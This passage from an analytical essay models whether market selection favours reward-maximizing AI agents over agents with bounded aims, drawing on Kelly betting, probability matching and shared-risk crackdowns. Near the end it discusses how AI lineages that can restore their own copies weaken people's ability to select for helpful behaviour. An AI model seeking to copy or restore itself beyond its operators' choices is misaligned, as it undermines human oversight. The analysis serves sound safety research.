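Suppose companies that prefer bounded-aim agents, and will pay for them, account for 30% of all spending on running agents. Their choice keeps the bounded-aim share at about 30%, but everyone else can switch to maximizers within months. The third premise is therefore true only in a limited form. A design's share follows the preferences of everyone who pays to run copies, weighted by their spending. If these companies lose money on their agents and cannot replace it, their share of the spending will shrink.

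For a large company with other businesses, that decline could be extremely slow. If running agents makes up a tenth of its spending, a 4.76% loss on the agents is a 0.48% loss on its total spending. If its growth falls behind by that same 0.48% each period, companies that use maximizers need about 1,900 periods to go from 1% to 99% of the market, compared with 188 if the companies did nothing but run agents. Even if each period lasts only a month, 1,900 periods would take about 160 years, and many other things will affect a company's fortunes in that time.

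Investors could act sooner by replacing the managers. They have little power to do this where one person controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and outsiders would struggle to notice $57 million a year in Meta's accounts. A small company that depends on new funding every year has less freedom than Meta.

Rivals may also be unable to copy the better design. Shulman pointed out that an improved emulation that multiplied as much as it could would drive down its own wages, leaving its developers with little profit from the improvement. A superorganism could limit its numbers to keep its price high. A developer that keeps the weights of the best model private can do something similar and use part of the profit to pay for restraint. Competition in that market need not push maximizers' profits to zero, so bounded-aim agents may earn less than maximizers without losing money. This protection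 lasts until a competitor releases a model nearly as good.

Having other businesses could also offer less protection as AI does more of a company's work. If running agents grew from a tenth of the company's spending to nine tenths, the takeover time for the same 5% difference in earnings would fall from about 1,900 periods to 210.

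## Why identical copies that all maximize can die out together

The takeover times above are based on maximizers having the same advantage in every period. But some events, such as a crackdown on pushy selling, would hurt every maximizer at once. Identical copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if that choice turns out badly, they can all fail at once. Firms are less exposed to this because they copy each other poorly.

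Suppose that the ratio of maximizers to bounded-aim agents grows by 5% in 49 months out of 50. In the other month, regulators shut down 95% of the maximizers and leave the bounded-aim agents alone. The ratio grows by an average of 3% a month, but the monthly changes compound, so over 50 months it is multiplied by 1.05^49 × 0.05, or about 0.55. If this pattern repeats, maximizers become a smaller share of the agents in the long run.

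### An environment that rewards the task four times in five

Thomas Brennan, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao studied an extreme version of this problem in *Alignment by Socialization*. All the copies in a lineage face the same choice between a task action, which completes the job, and a conduct action, which follows a rule. For example, an assistant asked for a document can send it or withhold it. The environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. Each copy that takes the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

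A single copy does best by always choosing the task, because it then succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, which on average is the fifth.

The lineage can instead have 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct. Each copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, but the lineage survives every generation and grows faster than with any other split.

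To see why, let p be the probability that the environment rewards the task, and f the share of copies that choose it. The lineage multiplies by m × f when the environment rewards the task and by m × (1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Logarithms turn these repeated multiplications into sums, so the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm:

growth rate = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope, p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero, which happens when f = p. The best split therefore matches how often the environment rewards each action. Subtracting the growth rate of any other split from that of the best one gives the loss:

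loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it compares how often the environment rewards each action with how often the copies take it. It is zero only if the two match.

For a 95/5 split, the loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = −0.137 + 0.277, or about 0.14 per generation. The 95/5 lineage has 19% more survivors than the 80/20 lineage when the environment rewards the task, but only a quarter as many when it rewards conduct. Its size relative to the 80/20 lineage typically shrinks by about 13% a generation, to less than a thousandth after 50 generations.

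The table assumes that each successful copy leaves two copies.

| Share of copies choosing the task | One copy's chance of success | Lineage's long-run growth per generation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 68% | +21% | 0 |
| 95% | 77% | +5% | 0.14 |
| 99% | 79% | −21% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out | Infinite |

Small departures from the best split reduce a lineage's growth very little. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that near the best split, doubling the departure roughly quadruples the loss. The growth rate of a lineage with an 82/18 split is only 0.0013 per generation lower than that of the 80/20 lineage, which would therefore need about 7,000 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. Selection would quickly remove lineages that always choose the task, but it would barely favor the best split over one close to it.

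### Gamblers and ants

The same arithmetic applies to betting. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets tips that are usually right and bets at even odds. Betting everything each time maximizes the gambler's expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing it is certain to go broke. Kelly showed that capital grows fastest in the long run if the gambler bets a fixed fraction of it, which is 60% when the tips are right 80% of the time. A win then multiplies the capital by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4, which are also the growth factors of the 80/20 lineage in the table.

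The gambler who bets everything is like the lineage that always chooses the task. After ten bets, the gambler has an 89% chance of having nothing, but the expected capital is still 110 times the starting amount because there is an 11% chance of having 1,024 times that amount.

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) uses this reasoning to explain why many animals, from ants to people, divide their choices between two options in proportion to how often each succeeds, even though they would do better on average by always choosing the one that succeeds more often. The model requires offspring to inherit their parents' odds of choosing each option, but it doesn't require intelligence.

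Economists have objected to Kelly's rule as advice for investors. Brennan and Lo cite Paul Samuelson's argument that maximizing long-run growth suits only people with a particular attitude to risk. This objection applies less to selection, because the fastest-growing lineage comes to outnumber the others whatever anyone prefers.

### Why this does not favour bounded aims

Selection among lineages favours long-run growth, which can conflict with maximizing each copy's expected reward. But in this example, the winning lineage still chooses the task 80% of the time. A lineage that always chose conduct would die out even sooner than one that always chose the task, after 1.25 generations on average instead of five.

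A market with 80% maximizers and 20% bounded-aim agents would not have the same protection as the 80/20 lineage. If each agent passed on a fixed choice, the first generation would eliminate one design, and the other would die out the next time the reward changed. In the winning lineage, each copy can make either choice, so the survivors' copies split between the two choices again.

The result also requires an environment that sometimes rewards conduct. Brennan, Lo and Zhao consider a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Here p is 1, so the lineage that always chooses the task grows fastest, and an 80/20 lineage falls behind by 20% every generation. A phone company manager who looks only at sales creates similar conditions.

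Training can also push agents toward maximizing. Brennan, Lo and Zhao trained small neural networks in a simulated environment with 144 situations. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions moved toward always taking the action that the environment rewarded more often in each situation. After 20,000 generations, their loss was at least 1.1 per generation, enough to cut a lineage's size by two-thirds each generation relative to a perfectly matched lineage. Networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept training on their whole history, had a loss of 0.001. Whether large language models behave the same way is an open question.

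### Identical copies have to choose separately

In an 80/20 lineage, copies must act differently even if their files are identical. This is possible because a language model's output is usually partly random. But if an operator turns the randomness off, identical copies that receive the same request will tend to give the same answer.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that mixing protects a lineage only if its copies choose independently. If the whole lineage makes a single random choice each generation, with an 80% chance of choosing the task, it has a 32% chance of dying out each time. It lasts about three generations on average, which is shorter than if it always chose the task.

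Independent choices also give little protection to a very small lineage. Five copies have a 33% chance of all choosing the task in the same generation, while for 200 copies the chance is negligible.

### When some copies survive or face different risks

In most markets, a bad month does not eliminate every agent that made the wrong choice. Brennan, Lo and Zhao therefore let copies that break a rule keep some of their usual offspring. If these copies keep 10%, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 89%. If they keep 20% or more, the fastest-growing lineage always chooses the task.

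The cost of restraint matters as well. In their main model, a copy that chooses conduct when the environment rewards the task leaves no offspring, whereas the phone company's bounded-aim agents only grow a little more slowly in ordinary months. Brennan and Lo's general formula covers this case. With a crackdown in one month out of 50, the best share of maximizing copies is:

0.98 / (1 − 0.05) + 0.02 / (1 − 1.05) = 0.63

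Maximizers' growth is 0.05 times that of bounded-aim agents in a bad month and 1.05 times in a good one. In the fastest-growing lineage, each copy would maximize with 63% probability each month and otherwise stop at twenty sales.

| How often the crackdown comes | Fastest-growing lineage |
|---|---|
| At least once in 20 months | Only bounded-aim behaviour |
| Between once in 20 and once in 400 months | A mixture |
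| Once in 400 months or less | Only maximizing |

Shared risk can therefore favour agents with bounded aims if they lose little by restraint and crackdowns are frequent, severe and aimed at maximizers. A failure of the model that both kinds of agent run on would not favour bounded aims, because it would remove the same proportion of each kind.

Copies may also face separate risks. One customer may welcome a sales pitch while another complains, so even if every agent pitches, some will succeed. If each copy's reward is independent of the others', a large lineage grows fastest when every copy chooses the action with the better odds. Brennan, Lo and Zhao found that when the task has an 80% chance of being rewarded, the best share of copies doing it is 88% if all copies face the same outcome in half of the generations, and 97% if they do in a tenth.

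Spreading copies across both actions is dangerous, however, if one copy's mistake leads a regulator or operator to withdraw the whole design. Brennan, Lo and Zhao modelled an agent that starts with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule and becomes more careful with experience. In a situation where people never reward breaking the rule, a single copy has a 98.6% chance of getting through 139 encounters without a violation. The chance that 100 copies all do so is only 25%.

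A built-in prohibition would prevent every violation, so selection could favour it in this case. But if people rewarded the forbidden action in 5% of encounters, and copies that refused it then left no offspring, a lineage with the prohibition would last only 20 encounters on average.

### Restoring a design from stored weights

In Brennan and Lo's model, a behaviour that dies out can return only through mutation, but an AI design can return whenever someone with its files decides to run it. GPT-4o returned this way after its users complained.

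A stored file does not preserve a design's share of running copies. Suppose the phone company's maximizers all fail and the manager restarts enough to make up 1% of her agents. With a 5% monthly advantage, they would need nearly eight years to reach half. If she restarts all of them the next day, the failure hardly affects selection. With a crackdown every 50 months, as in the earlier example, the maximizers' share grows in the long run as long as more than about 9% of them survive or return each time.

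Whether she restores them probably depends on why they failed. If the cause was a technical fault, she could repair the system and start the same agents again. If it was a permanent ban on pushy selling, the restored agents would break the law again, and the market in which they made money would be gone even though their files were intact.

Kelly described a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar to bet each week and does not let him reinvest his winnings. Kelly advised him to bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, because a loss one week does not reduce the next week's bet. An operator who always restores the same number of copies is in a similar position. If the phone company starts every month with 200 copies from a stored file, it can choose the agent that earns most on average. In a disastrous month it loses that month's earnings, but it can still run 200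 copies the next month.

Restoration can also favour restraint if people choose which copies to restore. In Lo and Zhao's model, some copies spend part of their resources on helping people, while others spend everything on making more copies. Suppose that helping reduces a copy's growth by 5% and that a shared failure occurs in 2% of cycles, after which copies return only if people restore them. If people restore only the helpful copies, 40% of the copies in the fastest-growing lineage help. If people restore both kinds equally, selection favours no helping, because helpful copies grow more slowly and get nothing extra.

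With these numbers, selection favours some helping even if people judge imperfectly, as long as they restore more than about 78% of the helpful copies and less than 22% of the others. The incentive to help weakens if the lineage can also restore itself. Even if people judge perfectly, the incentive disappears once the lineage can restore about 41% as many copies by itself as people would.
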